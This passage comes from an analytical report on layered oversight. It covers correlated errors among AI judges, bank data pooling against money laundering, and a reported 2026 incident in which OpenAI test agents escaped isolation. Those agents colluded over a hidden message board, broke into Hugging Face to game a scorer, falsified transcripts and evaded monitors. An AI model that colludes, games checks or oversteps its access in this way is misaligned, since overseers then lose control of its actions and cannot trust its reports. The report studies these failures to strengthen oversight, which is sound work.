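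Sagan's argument is therefore a good reason to examine what each added person does, but not to expect harm. His point about corrupt guards may matter most when the monitors are AI models, because an organisation that adds a misaligned model to its monitors gives another potential insider threat access to the evidence.

### How to tell whether AI models make the same mistakes

Unlike people, AI models do not get tired or bored, and an organisation can run a dozen of them cheaply. Whether a dozen are better than one depends on how much their mistakes overlap. How often they agree is a poor measure of that overlap, since two very good models will agree on most questions because both are right.

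Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, got around this by looking only at questions that both models had answered wrongly. One set of results covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing wrong answers at random would pick the same one a third of the time. On average, pairs of models picked the same one 60 percent of the time. In another set, covering 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent expected by chance.

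Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An AI judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will accept the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same family.

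*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that also takes account of how often two models go wrong together. Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 810 questions and both wrong on 10. They would choose the same wrong answer on about 3 of those 10, so they would agree on about 813 questions by chance alone.

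Suppose both models are right on 860 questions and both wrong on 60, and give the same wrong answer on 45 of those 60. They then agree on 905 questions, about 92 more than expected by chance. If they agreed on all 1,000, they would exceed chance by about 187. Dividing 92 by 187 gives a score of 0.49. A score of 0 would mean the models agreed no more than independent models of the same accuracy, and 1 would mean they always agreed.

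The score is (*observed* − *expected*) ÷ (1 − *expected*), where both terms are shares of all the questions. The full version, called CAPA, uses the probability that each model gives to each answer. Two models that split their probability almost evenly between the same two answers therefore do not count as opposites just because their top answers differ.

Goel and colleagues used this measure to compare nine AI judges with 39 models whose answers the judges marked. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. Among 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, including when they came from different developers. The study does not establish why, and it measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, which are much simpler to answer than an agent's work is to review.

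### What panels of AI judges add

Researchers can also estimate how many independent judges would provide as much information as a group whose errors are correlated. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *r*, the group provides about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. The value of *r* is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they are identical. The errors of the three monitors with a shared blind spot have a correlation of 0.375, so they provide about as much information as 1.7 independent monitors.

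*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine AI models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to no more than 2.6 independent ones.

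A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0 percent of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8 percent. If the judges' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94 percent of the time. More sophisticated ways to combine the votes closed at most 11 percent of that gap. In two other sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel.

A majority vote is a hard test for extra monitors, because poor judges can outvote a good one. If every alarm is investigated instead, a poor monitor cannot cancel a good one's warning, although its false alarms may make that warning harder to notice. With this approach, the most relevant figure is how often all the judges are wrong at once. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. Some of these questions may have been ambiguous, so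 that the majority human answer was unreliable. That would make the AI judges' mistakes look more alike than they are.

Newer models are more accurate but no more independent of one another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs.

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
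|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six of these larger models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| The six larger and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Three judges from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, all made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Errors were about as similar between models from different companies as among the three Gemini models. They were much less similar between large and small models, with an average correlation of 0.07.

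Adding the small models doubled the equivalent number of judges and produced the most independent panel, but the three most accurate models did better without them. On a second set of 300 pairs, where the larger models had a much smaller advantage, the mixed panel did best. Hossain and colleagues warn that the equivalent number measures lost information and does not predict how accurate a vote will be. A low average correlation can be misleading if the errors are concentrated in one group of judges that can swing the vote.

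Other 2026 results support the same conclusion. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models was right 89.61 percent of the time, only 0.06 points more than the best single judge. No debate between models did better than its strongest member working alone. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared large language models with a cheaper kind of AI judge. On 83 cases where the cheaper judge had been confidently wrong, the combined verdict of three stronger language models repeated its wrong answer 82 times. Some of the reference answers may have been wrong, but it would take a great many errors to explain that overlap.

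### Choosing a second checker

These results support the idea that a second checker helps to the extent that it differs from the first in information, method and incentive. The same AI model run again with new instructions differs very little. Another company's model differs somewhat more but may share many of the same mistakes. A person who compares the model's report with records from an outside system has different information and a different method, and may find a problem that ten more models reading the report would miss.

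The evidence for the three differences is uneven. Cymek's experiment gives direct evidence about incentives, because it changed what people expected to hear about their own work and their performance changed too. The evidence about AI methods covers hundreds of models, but they were tested mostly on exam questions and short comparisons. The evidence about information is more mixed, since prompted checks had no measurable effect for the Sydney nurses, while inspectors who saw a colleague's marks did well.

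The evidence on whether more information helps checkers is mixed, so joining separate teams' records could help or hurt. A reviewer who reads all the evidence about an employee or an AI model can notice a pattern, but may stop looking after first reading that three colleagues found nothing wrong. An organisation could share the evidence and withhold the colleagues' conclusions until the reviewer has reached one.

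It can also measure how much its monitors overlap by giving them all the same cases with known answers and comparing which ones they miss. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples. This test would have revealed the difference between the monitors that together catch 94 percent of harmful acts and those that together catch 79 percent, but only if the cases included some of the hidden kind. People who share the monitors' blind spot might not think to include such cases, while someone trying to deceive the monitors would look for them. None of the experiments included an opponent who studied the checkers and adapted to them, so the shared errors they measured probably understate the danger from such an opponent.

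## Anti-money-laundering: what is gained when monitors pool what they see

The experiments with programs and AI judges mostly combined the checkers' verdicts. Monitors can also combine the evidence behind their verdicts, which helps when each has seen too little to report. Banks have tried this against money launderers, who often spread their activity over several banks.

### Why one bank sees so little

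Launderers disguise where illegal money came from. They typically put it into the financial system, move it through a series of accounts to hide its route, and then spend or invest it as if they had earned it honestly. *Project Aurora* (2023), a study by the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, describes two common techniques. One is using money mules, people who receive money and pass it on for someone else, sometimes without knowing why. The other is smurfing, which means splitting a large sum into amounts small enough to avoid reporting rules.

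A bank can see its own customers' accounts and who is on the other side of each payment, but not where the money goes next. If a money mule receives 900 euros and sends 850 to an account at another bank, the transfer may look like an ordinary payment to a builder, and the next bank in the chain sees much the same. The evidence is scattered across banks, and asking each one to be more suspicious is a poor remedy because an estimated 90 to 95 percent of banks' alerts already concern legitimate payments.

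According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Dutch government argued for joint monitoring on the grounds that criminals often keep money at different banks to avoid detection. Launderers are customers rather than insiders, but they have what an insider needs to exploit a gap deliberately. They can learn from published law how little banks share, choose where to open accounts, and treat questions from a bank or a closed account as a sign that the bank has noticed something. But general statements by officials are weaker evidence of deliberate exploitation than the detailed inquiries into Kerviel and Hanssen.

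### Adding up nine weak signals

Suppose a company launders money through accounts at nine banks, and each bank scores its account for unusual activity. Honest companies score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of their scores fall between −1 and 1. Laundering raises the company's average score to 1.5 at every bank. Each bank raises an alarm when a score reaches 3, which happens for an honest account 0.135 percent of the time.

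A bank notices the launderer only if chance variation adds another 1.5 to the launderer's score, which has a probability of 6.7 percent. The probability that all nine banks stay silent is 0.933⁹, or 54 percent, so the probability that at least one raises an alarm is 46 percent.

If the banks add their nine scores together, the launderer's total averages 9 × 1.5, or 13.5. The random variations partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the total is only √9, or 3. An alarm set at three standard deviations goes off when the total reaches 9. The launderer's average is 4.5 standard deviations above normal, so the launderer sets off the alarm 93 percent of the time. An honest company also has only one alarm to set off by chance instead of nine, so false alarms fall to about a ninth.

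The comparison looks very different if only one bank has any evidence. In the third column below, that bank's average score for the launderer is 4.5 and the other eight see nothing unusual.

| Alarms in use | Launderers caught, evidence spread evenly | Launderers caught, evidence at one bank | Honest companies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine separate alarms | 46% | 93% | 1.2% |
| One alarm on the total | 93% | 7% | 0.135% |
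| Both | 94% | 93% | 1.3% |

Adding the scores hides one strong signal in the random variation of eight banks. Banks should therefore keep their separate alarms alongside the pool, even though this means losing the reduction in false alarms that the pool alone would give.

The 93 percent figure also depends on the banks' random variations being independent. Christmas trading, for example, might make an honest shop's accounts look unusual at every bank at once. If the variations at different banks have a correlation of just 0.1, and the alarm stays at three standard deviations of the total, the pool catches 64 percent of launderers. At a correlation of 0.3, it catches 29 percent.

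The banks must also know that the nine accounts belong together. This is easy if all nine are in one company's name, but much harder if they belong to nine different money mules. American agencies had similar trouble connecting BCCI with its front men. The banks must share scores as well as alarms. The chance that two or more of the nine banks raise an alarm is only 12 percent, so a combined record of alarms would usually contain at most one entry.

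### Project Aurora's simulated banks

Because real payment records are confidential, Project Aurora tested pooling on two months of simulated payments among 155,250 people and businesses, made through 29 financial institutions in six countries. The simulation included smurfing and more elaborate layering schemes among the ordinary payments. The project compared what monitors could find with data from one institution, one country or all six countries.

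The study compared a set of fixed rules, like those many banks use, with four machine-learning models. The best was a graph neural network, which learns from the connections between accounts. Given everyone's payments, it found about 80 percent of the launderers. Two of the simpler models improved little with more data, so pooling is of limited use without a method that can use those connections.

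The researchers then tested four ways for banks to collaborate while protecting customers' privacy. In three of them, banks encrypted customers' identities and added random noise to the payment data before pooling it. In the fourth, they used federated learning, in which each bank trains a common model on its own records and shares only the changes to the model.

| Arrangement | Launderers found | Reduction in false alarms |
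|---|---|---|
| Single banks using fixed rules | Up to 25% | Baseline |
| Single banks using machine learning | More than twice as many | About 40% |
| Banks share a model but no payment data | 60–70% | 40% |
| Banks pool data within each country | 60% | 75–80% |
| Countries pool data internally and share a model | 70% | Over 75% |
| Banks pool data across borders | 75% | 80% |

The project's best-known result is that machine learning pooled across banks found up to three times as many launderers as fixed rules at single banks. At least half of the improvement came from replacing the rules with machine learning, which a bank can do without sharing anything.

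Pooling did more to reveal how launderers were connected. Banks that shared only a model became better at spotting their own suspicious accounts, but could miss links to accounts at other banks. Pools within one country missed the parts of a network abroad. Investigators need the links between accounts to find the people running a scheme, instead of closing one money mule's account at a time.

Simulated data cannot show how many real launderers pooling data would catch. The researchers knew which accounts were used for laundering, while a real bank knows only about the launderers someone has already caught. They also assumed that every institution recorded payments completely and in the same format, and that laundering patterns stayed the same over time. Real launderers would probably change their methods once they learned that banks were pooling data. The researchers called for long trials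 with real data, run alongside existing monitoring. A second phase, announced in July 2025 on the web page for the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora*, is meant to include some such trials.

### A smaller gain over better-informed banks

*Project Hertha*, a later simulation by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, isolated the effect of pooling more cleanly. It modelled 1.8 million British accounts at eight banks, with 308 million payments over a year and 2,000 laundering schemes of ten kinds. The banks could see everything about their own customers, while the payment system's operator could see limited data about payments between all the banks. Both used the same type of machine-learning model and flagged the same share of accounts.

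Working alone, the banks found 44 percent of the illicit accounts and the payment operator found 39 percent. When the banks added the operator's risk scores to their own models, they found 49 percent. The share found rose more for kinds of scheme missing from the training data, from 33 to 41 percent. The BIS Innovation Hub calls the overall gain "material, but small".

Hertha is the better guide to what banks with good monitoring of their own would gain from sharing risk scores. Aurora also planted only complex schemes well suited to showing the benefits of pooling, while some of Hertha's involved few accounts or relied partly on cash. Hertha doesn't rule out larger gains from pooling the payment data itself, or pooling across borders, which it did not test.

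The payment operator's scores helped most with schemes that used many accounts at many banks, as in the nine-bank example, and were much less useful for schemes with few accounts. Banks would have done worse relying on the operator's scores alone than using their own monitoring. They did best when their models learned from past cases which kinds of scheme the operator's scores were good at finding.

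### What the Dutch banks pooled

In July 2020, five Dutch banks (ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank) founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) to pool data on real customers. TMNL analysed the time, destination and value of payments by business customers. The banks replaced company names, account numbers and registration numbers with codes before sending the data, and TMNL could not identify a company without a bank's key.

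TMNL's chief executive, Siegers, explains in *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* that TMNL looked for unusual patterns that no bank could see by itself. That describes the pool's purpose but does not show how many launderers the banks would otherwise have missed. The Dutch financial intelligence unit, which receives banks' reports of unusual payments, evidently saw some value in the pool, because it called the banks' decision to close TMNL "premature" (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Dutch FIU laments 'premature' wind down of TMNL*). But the unit benefits from better reports without bearing most of the costs of pooling, so its opinion is only modest evidence that TMNL worked.

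FIU-Nederland had reason to want better reports. In 2023 it received reports of more than two million payments and declared 180,578 suspicious, according to its *Annual review 2023* (2024). Those figures cover nearly 2,000 institutions of all kinds, so they do not measure TMNL's performance.

### How European law ended the pool

TMNL began work before Dutch law clearly allowed everything the banks wanted it to do. The financial intelligence unit, the central bank and two ministries supported the project, but the law still prohibited banks from outsourcing their monitoring, as ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring* reported. A government bill would have lifted that ban and let banks pool data on all their customers' payments, except those under 100 euros made by private individuals.

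The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation is broader than the bill in one respect. It allows all institutions with anti-money-laundering duties to take part, anywhere in the EU, according to a Dutch government comparison, *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring*. But they may share data only about customers who are linked to higher risk or about whom they need to gather more information. TMNL had included businesses whatever their risk, and Mondaq's *Joint Approach To Money Laundering By Dutch Banks Under Fire!* (2024) identified this as the main conflict with the regulation.

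In November 2023 TMNL was still inviting more banks to join (AML Intelligence, *Dutch financial crime coalition TMNL is opening up membership to more banks*, 2023). Eight months later its owners decided to wind it down because they considered its model incompatible with the regulation (O'Donoghue, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*, 2024). The government then dropped joint monitoring from its bill.

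Limiting the pool to risky customers protects many innocent people, but it can exclude the evidence that is most useful to pool. In the nine-bank example, if a bank could share a company's score only when it was above 2, then on average fewer than three of the nine banks would have anything to share about the launderer.

A much better limit would let all nine banks share their scores for a company only if at least one of them scored it above 2. The pool would still catch about 92 percent of launderers, but it would receive data about only 19 percent of honest companies with nine accounts, instead of all of them. So the value of pooling under the European regulation may depend on whether one bank's concern about a customer is enough to let the others share their data.

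The regulation applies from July 2027. In *NextGen Poortwachters*, the Dutch banking association (NVB) expects it to offer many new possibilities, and also wants banks to stop making checks that barely hinder criminals. The campaign group Privacy First is asking for safeguards against unchecked profiling, according to Statewatch's *More profiling and surveillance under new EU anti-money laundering rules*.

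### Privacy and wrongly flagged customers

Pooling exposes many innocent people's payments to find a few criminals. The Dutch data protection authority called the bill "a banking dragnet" that would open the way to unprecedented mass surveillance, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA says money laundering bill would cause 'unprecedented mass surveillance'* (2022). The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, warned that joint monitoring could lead to exclusion and discrimination, in an opinion quoted by Privacy First. Both thought the government had not shown that pooling was necessary and proportionate.

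Replacing names with codes reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because a bank must eventually identify the customer to act on a warning. Project Aurora's researchers had hoped to analyse fully encrypted data, but the encrypted files were too large for their computers, so they encrypted only the identities and added noise to the rest. In the simulation, these protections reduced detection relatively little, from 80 percent of launderers to about 75 percent in the best pool.

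In its formal advice, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, also objected that sharing would have limited effect because only Dutch institutions would take part. Aurora's results support this objection, since the national pools missed the foreign parts of each network. But a cross-border pool would expose even more people's payments, which would strengthen the authority's main objection.

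Pooling could help or hurt customers wrongly suspected of laundering. It reduced false alarms in both simulations, so fewer innocent people might face questions. But an honest company that one bank turns away can usually try another, and a false alarm shared by every bank could leave it unable to open an account anywhere. The data protection authority warned that a related proposal, under which institutions would ask one another about high-risk customers, could make some people "unbankable".

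Banks have a financial reason to drop such customers even when the suspicion is weak. A director of a large bank told a financial supervisor that reviewing an ordinary customer by hand once wipes out the profit from that customer. The share of flagged accounts that are innocent also depends on how many accounts the monitors flag. In Hertha, only 5 percent of the 500 accounts that the payment operator considered riskiest were innocent. When it flagged enough accounts to catch 51 percent of the illicit ones, 73 percent of those it flagged were innocent.

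### One system that everyone depends on

A pool also concentrates risks that separate banks would face one at a time. The BIS Innovation Hub warns that so much data in one place would attract hackers, organised criminals and hostile states, who might steal or corrupt it. An insider with access to the pool could also learn which customers were under suspicion at every bank, much as Hanssen used the FBI's case files to follow its search for spies.

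If banks relied on the pool instead of their own monitoring, they would also all share its mistakes. A launderer who found a kind of payment that the common model did not flag could use it at any of the banks. The Dutch bill would have reduced this risk by keeping each bank's legal duty to monitor its own customers. Paying for both systems is expensive, but the banks' separate alarms would keep working if the pool failed, and would still catch launderers whose activity is obvious at a single bank.

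## How AI developers divide oversight, and what the incidents of 2026 show

Dutch banks ran into legal limits when they pooled their records. An AI developer faces fewer of these limits because it already owns most of the records of what its models do inside the company, but it may not have anyone who reads them together. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had come across signs of trouble three times in the previous seven weeks, and each time the agents' work continued or soon resumed.

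### Who watches a frontier model

OpenAI has separate teams for testing new models, alignment and security. Some security staff are on call to respond to alerts. Automated monitors read some models' actions and chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before acting.

OpenAI's technical report on the July incident also describes two bodies above these teams. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, judges whether safeguards are adequate and makes recommendations to management. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security independently of management.

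Each team sees a different kind of evidence. If an agent starts probing a network during a test, a security tool may register only unusual traffic, while the agent's chain of thought may show what it is trying to do. The researchers running the test may look mainly at the agent's score.

### The outside assessors

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have recently let outsiders into this arrangement. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

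Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows this material to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can. Anthropic wants these evaluators to own no shares in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors, each working within an agreed scope. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the alignment or control of themselves or their successors (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They will look for this in training, in tests and in OpenAI's own use of the models, and will check whether a monitor could detect the reasoning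 behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended).

Apollo and Transluce will both examine OpenAI's tests, so one may notice what the other misses. But both will depend heavily on OpenAI for their evidence. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, and that many AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Apollo at least secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, so readers can tell which questions it could not investigate.

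OpenAI has also tried to influence what assessors examine and when their findings become public. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published four areas and seven principles for assessors' work, including time to fix problems before publication. A delay is sensible when a finding would help attackers, but it also means that other developers with the same weakness learn about it later.

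### Who holds the joined record

Only a model's developer could combine the transcripts, network logs, test results and staff reports about it into one complete record, because no one else has them all. Outside assessors see only what the developer allows.

METR comes closest to having an overview of the industry. It works inside both companies, and each developer that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave METR access to its most capable internal models and described how it monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each developer. The developers approved what non-public information METR could disclose, so if METR saw the same weakness at two companies, it might not be free to tell either about the other.

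The public sees much less of the evidence than METR does. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second reader would be especially useful.

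After the July incident, METR urged companies to log misbehaviour by agents systematically and investigate the most serious cases, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work, as The Decoder reported. Such a log would be a good start on a joined record, but to explain what went wrong in July, it would also have to include what the staff noticed and decided.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

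The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet, with some of its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. An unreleased research model took most of the actions that followed.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, reconstructs how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated through an improvised message board. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

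This was collusion, since OpenAI had separated the agents as a safeguard. By working together, they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments to the others. But agents also duplicated and obstructed each other's work, and some refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. Their refusals might have alerted OpenAI, but it was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests.

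The agents' apparent motive was to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the answers by cheating, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, not to steal the answers. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not actually check how the agents obtained their answers.

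### What OpenAI's staff noticed

The agents' activity left signs that several people saw before the attack, as OpenAI's own account shows.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | A security tool, then on-call staff | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to ExploitGym and a message board | The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
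| 5 July | Security responders | Signs that someone had taken control of a shared internal service, which had broken down | They repaired the service, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion into its systems | It disclosed the intrusion publicly |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security tool | Unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |
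| 20 July | Both companies | The same login credentials in both investigations | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |

The alert of 27 June was the best opportunity to stop the agents. The on-call staff knew which test was responsible and that agents were using a message board, and they could recommend stopping the run. They had enough evidence to see that the isolation had failed, so a misjudgement of the danger explains their decision better than a gap between teams does.

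Even so, eight days later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. Information had therefore been lost within the security response, as well as between that response and the team that saw the board in May. OpenAI does not name that team or say whom the team told.

The leaders apparently treated the incident as a software compromise, and their staff repaired it competently. They removed exposed credentials, blocked the known weakness and reported it to the software's developer. The repair also happened to wipe the message board. But it did not address the agents' tendency to cooperate and cheat, and they were in contact again within about a day of the restart. Examiners in the Madoff case narrowed the problem in a similar way when they were told of suspected fictitious trades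 but looked for a more familiar offence.

A single record of all three sightings would have shown agents repeatedly communicating, reaching the internet and taking over a service. That would have been a much stronger reason to keep the tests shut down than any one sighting. Even that might not have been enough, given how the on-call staff judged the evidence in June. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account OpenAI published the same day, uses "should" instead of "could".

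OpenAI's automated monitors also did not cover these tests, although they already read the chain of thought in many of its training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI had improved its monitors with this incident in mind, and an alert helps only if the people who receive it act. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the systems OpenAI did have running never warned the researchers conducting the test.

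### How two companies put the evidence together

OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible until about a week after the attack. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face knew by then that someone had broken in, but the records of the agents responsible were at OpenAI.

The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own network, where agents had continued to extend their access since the attack. At first nothing connected the alert with Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account outside the company, and they asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

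As at Société Générale, a call to an outside organisation settled within about a day what internal records had left unclear. Hugging Face could help because it had its own logs and had noticed the intrusion independently. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a company with poor security records, finding the link might have taken much longer.

The events of 19 July also show the risk of reviewing each test by itself. Agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI treated these as separate test runs, but the later agents built on the earlier ones' work.

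### Who has checked this account

Almost everything public about what OpenAI's staff knew comes from OpenAI. The company agreed with METR and Redwood that the two groups would study the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Their scope excluded the incidents during training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's network and the quality of OpenAI's response. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm it.

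OpenAI did submit to some other scrutiny, as the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its main findings and the board's safety committee oversaw the review, according to a statement by OpenAI (2026). The admissions about May and June are also embarrassing enough to be credible. Société Générale's inspectors were likewise frank about many failures, but they worked for the bank, and an insider's report can be accurate in what it includes and still omit something important.

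METR's evidence also came from OpenAI. The investigators spent six days at the company and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts that it supplied. When they pointed out that an earlier set was incomplete, OpenAI cooperated by inviting them back and providing a fuller one. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for the work. It acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some judgement calls in drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but an assessor that needs an invitation has a reason to be tactful, unlike a bank supervisor with legal powers.

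### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it tests the model with access to tools or trains it by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful behaviour. For its more powerful Astra models, the requirement also covers every other use with tools. This closes the coverage gap that mattered most in July, if the monitors work and staff apply the rule everywhere.

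The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and those staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the on-call staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would need a good reason to do so. The rule will interrupt some harmless work, so staff may feel pressure to dismiss alerts quickly, as Société Générale's controllers did once they had an explanation.

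OpenAI is also specifying which teams must join the response to misaligned behaviour, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. This directly addresses the problem of hand-offs that no one is responsible for. The procedure covers concerns raised by employees as well as automated alerts, which matters because an internal team was the first known to notice the behaviour. But sending each concern to the right team does not ensure that someone compares it with earlier concerns about the same model. For that, OpenAI would need to make a particular person or team responsible for keeping a combined record.

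### Whether a model has exploited a gap between teams

The July attack was the most severe of many incidents. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which frontier models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The cases included escapes from test environments, new message boards and attempts to bypass monitors. Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed that their models also broke into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

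The total is hard to interpret because it comes from unnamed sources and includes failed attempts, and some of the tests were designed to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the cases are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 percent of runs, but escaping was the only way to solve the task. Companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate produces many incidents.

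To exploit a division between two monitors, rather than just try to get past one, an AI model has to know how oversight is divided, choose where to act, and get feedback. Public evidence on these three conditions is weak even for the July incident, which is the best documented.

The agents studied how OpenAI would check their work but concentrated on the automated scorer. They read a published description of the test and drew the wrong conclusion about OpenAI's version. There is no clear public evidence that any agent worked out which OpenAI team monitored what, or knew the chain-of-thought monitors were off.

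The agents could reach many internal and outside systems, so they had considerable choice over how to act. After the repair of 5 July, they found a different way to communicate. A simpler explanation than evasion of the security team is that the old route no longer worked and agents with impossible tasks looked for another. The main research model had also been trained while the earlier message board existed, so it may have learned to look for such channels. OpenAI put the agents in the unmonitored environment; they did not move there to avoid the monitors.

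An agent could tell when a technical barrier blocked it, but nothing published shows that agents knew about the staff's inquiries in June and July, or took the restart of testing as a sign that they were safe. Hanssen, by contrast, searched the FBI's files for signs of an investigation.

The agents came closer to exploiting a shared source, the transcript, which several monitors may rely on. METR found that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, although it did not see them alter the original records afterwards. OpenAI found no effect on the logs that its scorers and monitors use. The agents were targeting the scorer. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to thwart human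 reviewers.

The incident therefore shows that misaligned agents did great damage while serious gaps in oversight were open, but not that a model recognised a division between oversight teams and used it. In that respect it is closer to the Hasan case, where the overseers created the gap themselves, than to the Kerviel or Hanssen cases. The agents were much more deceptive than Hasan, but mainly towards an automated scorer.

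This is only moderate evidence that models are not yet exploiting such divisions. METR had to delegate much of its reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and its transcripts came almost entirely from one week. Many of the other incidents are still unpublished. The known incidents are also only those that somebody noticed, and a model that successfully exploited a gap between teams would be less likely to be noticed.

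## What the cases share, and what larger collections of insider cases add

The July 2026 incident resembles some of the human cases more than others. The table compares all six cases and shows whether each insider met the three conditions for deliberately exploiting a gap.

| Case | Main seams | Knew how oversight was divided? | Could choose where to act? | Could tell whether anyone had noticed? | Evidence before the end | What ended it |
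|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
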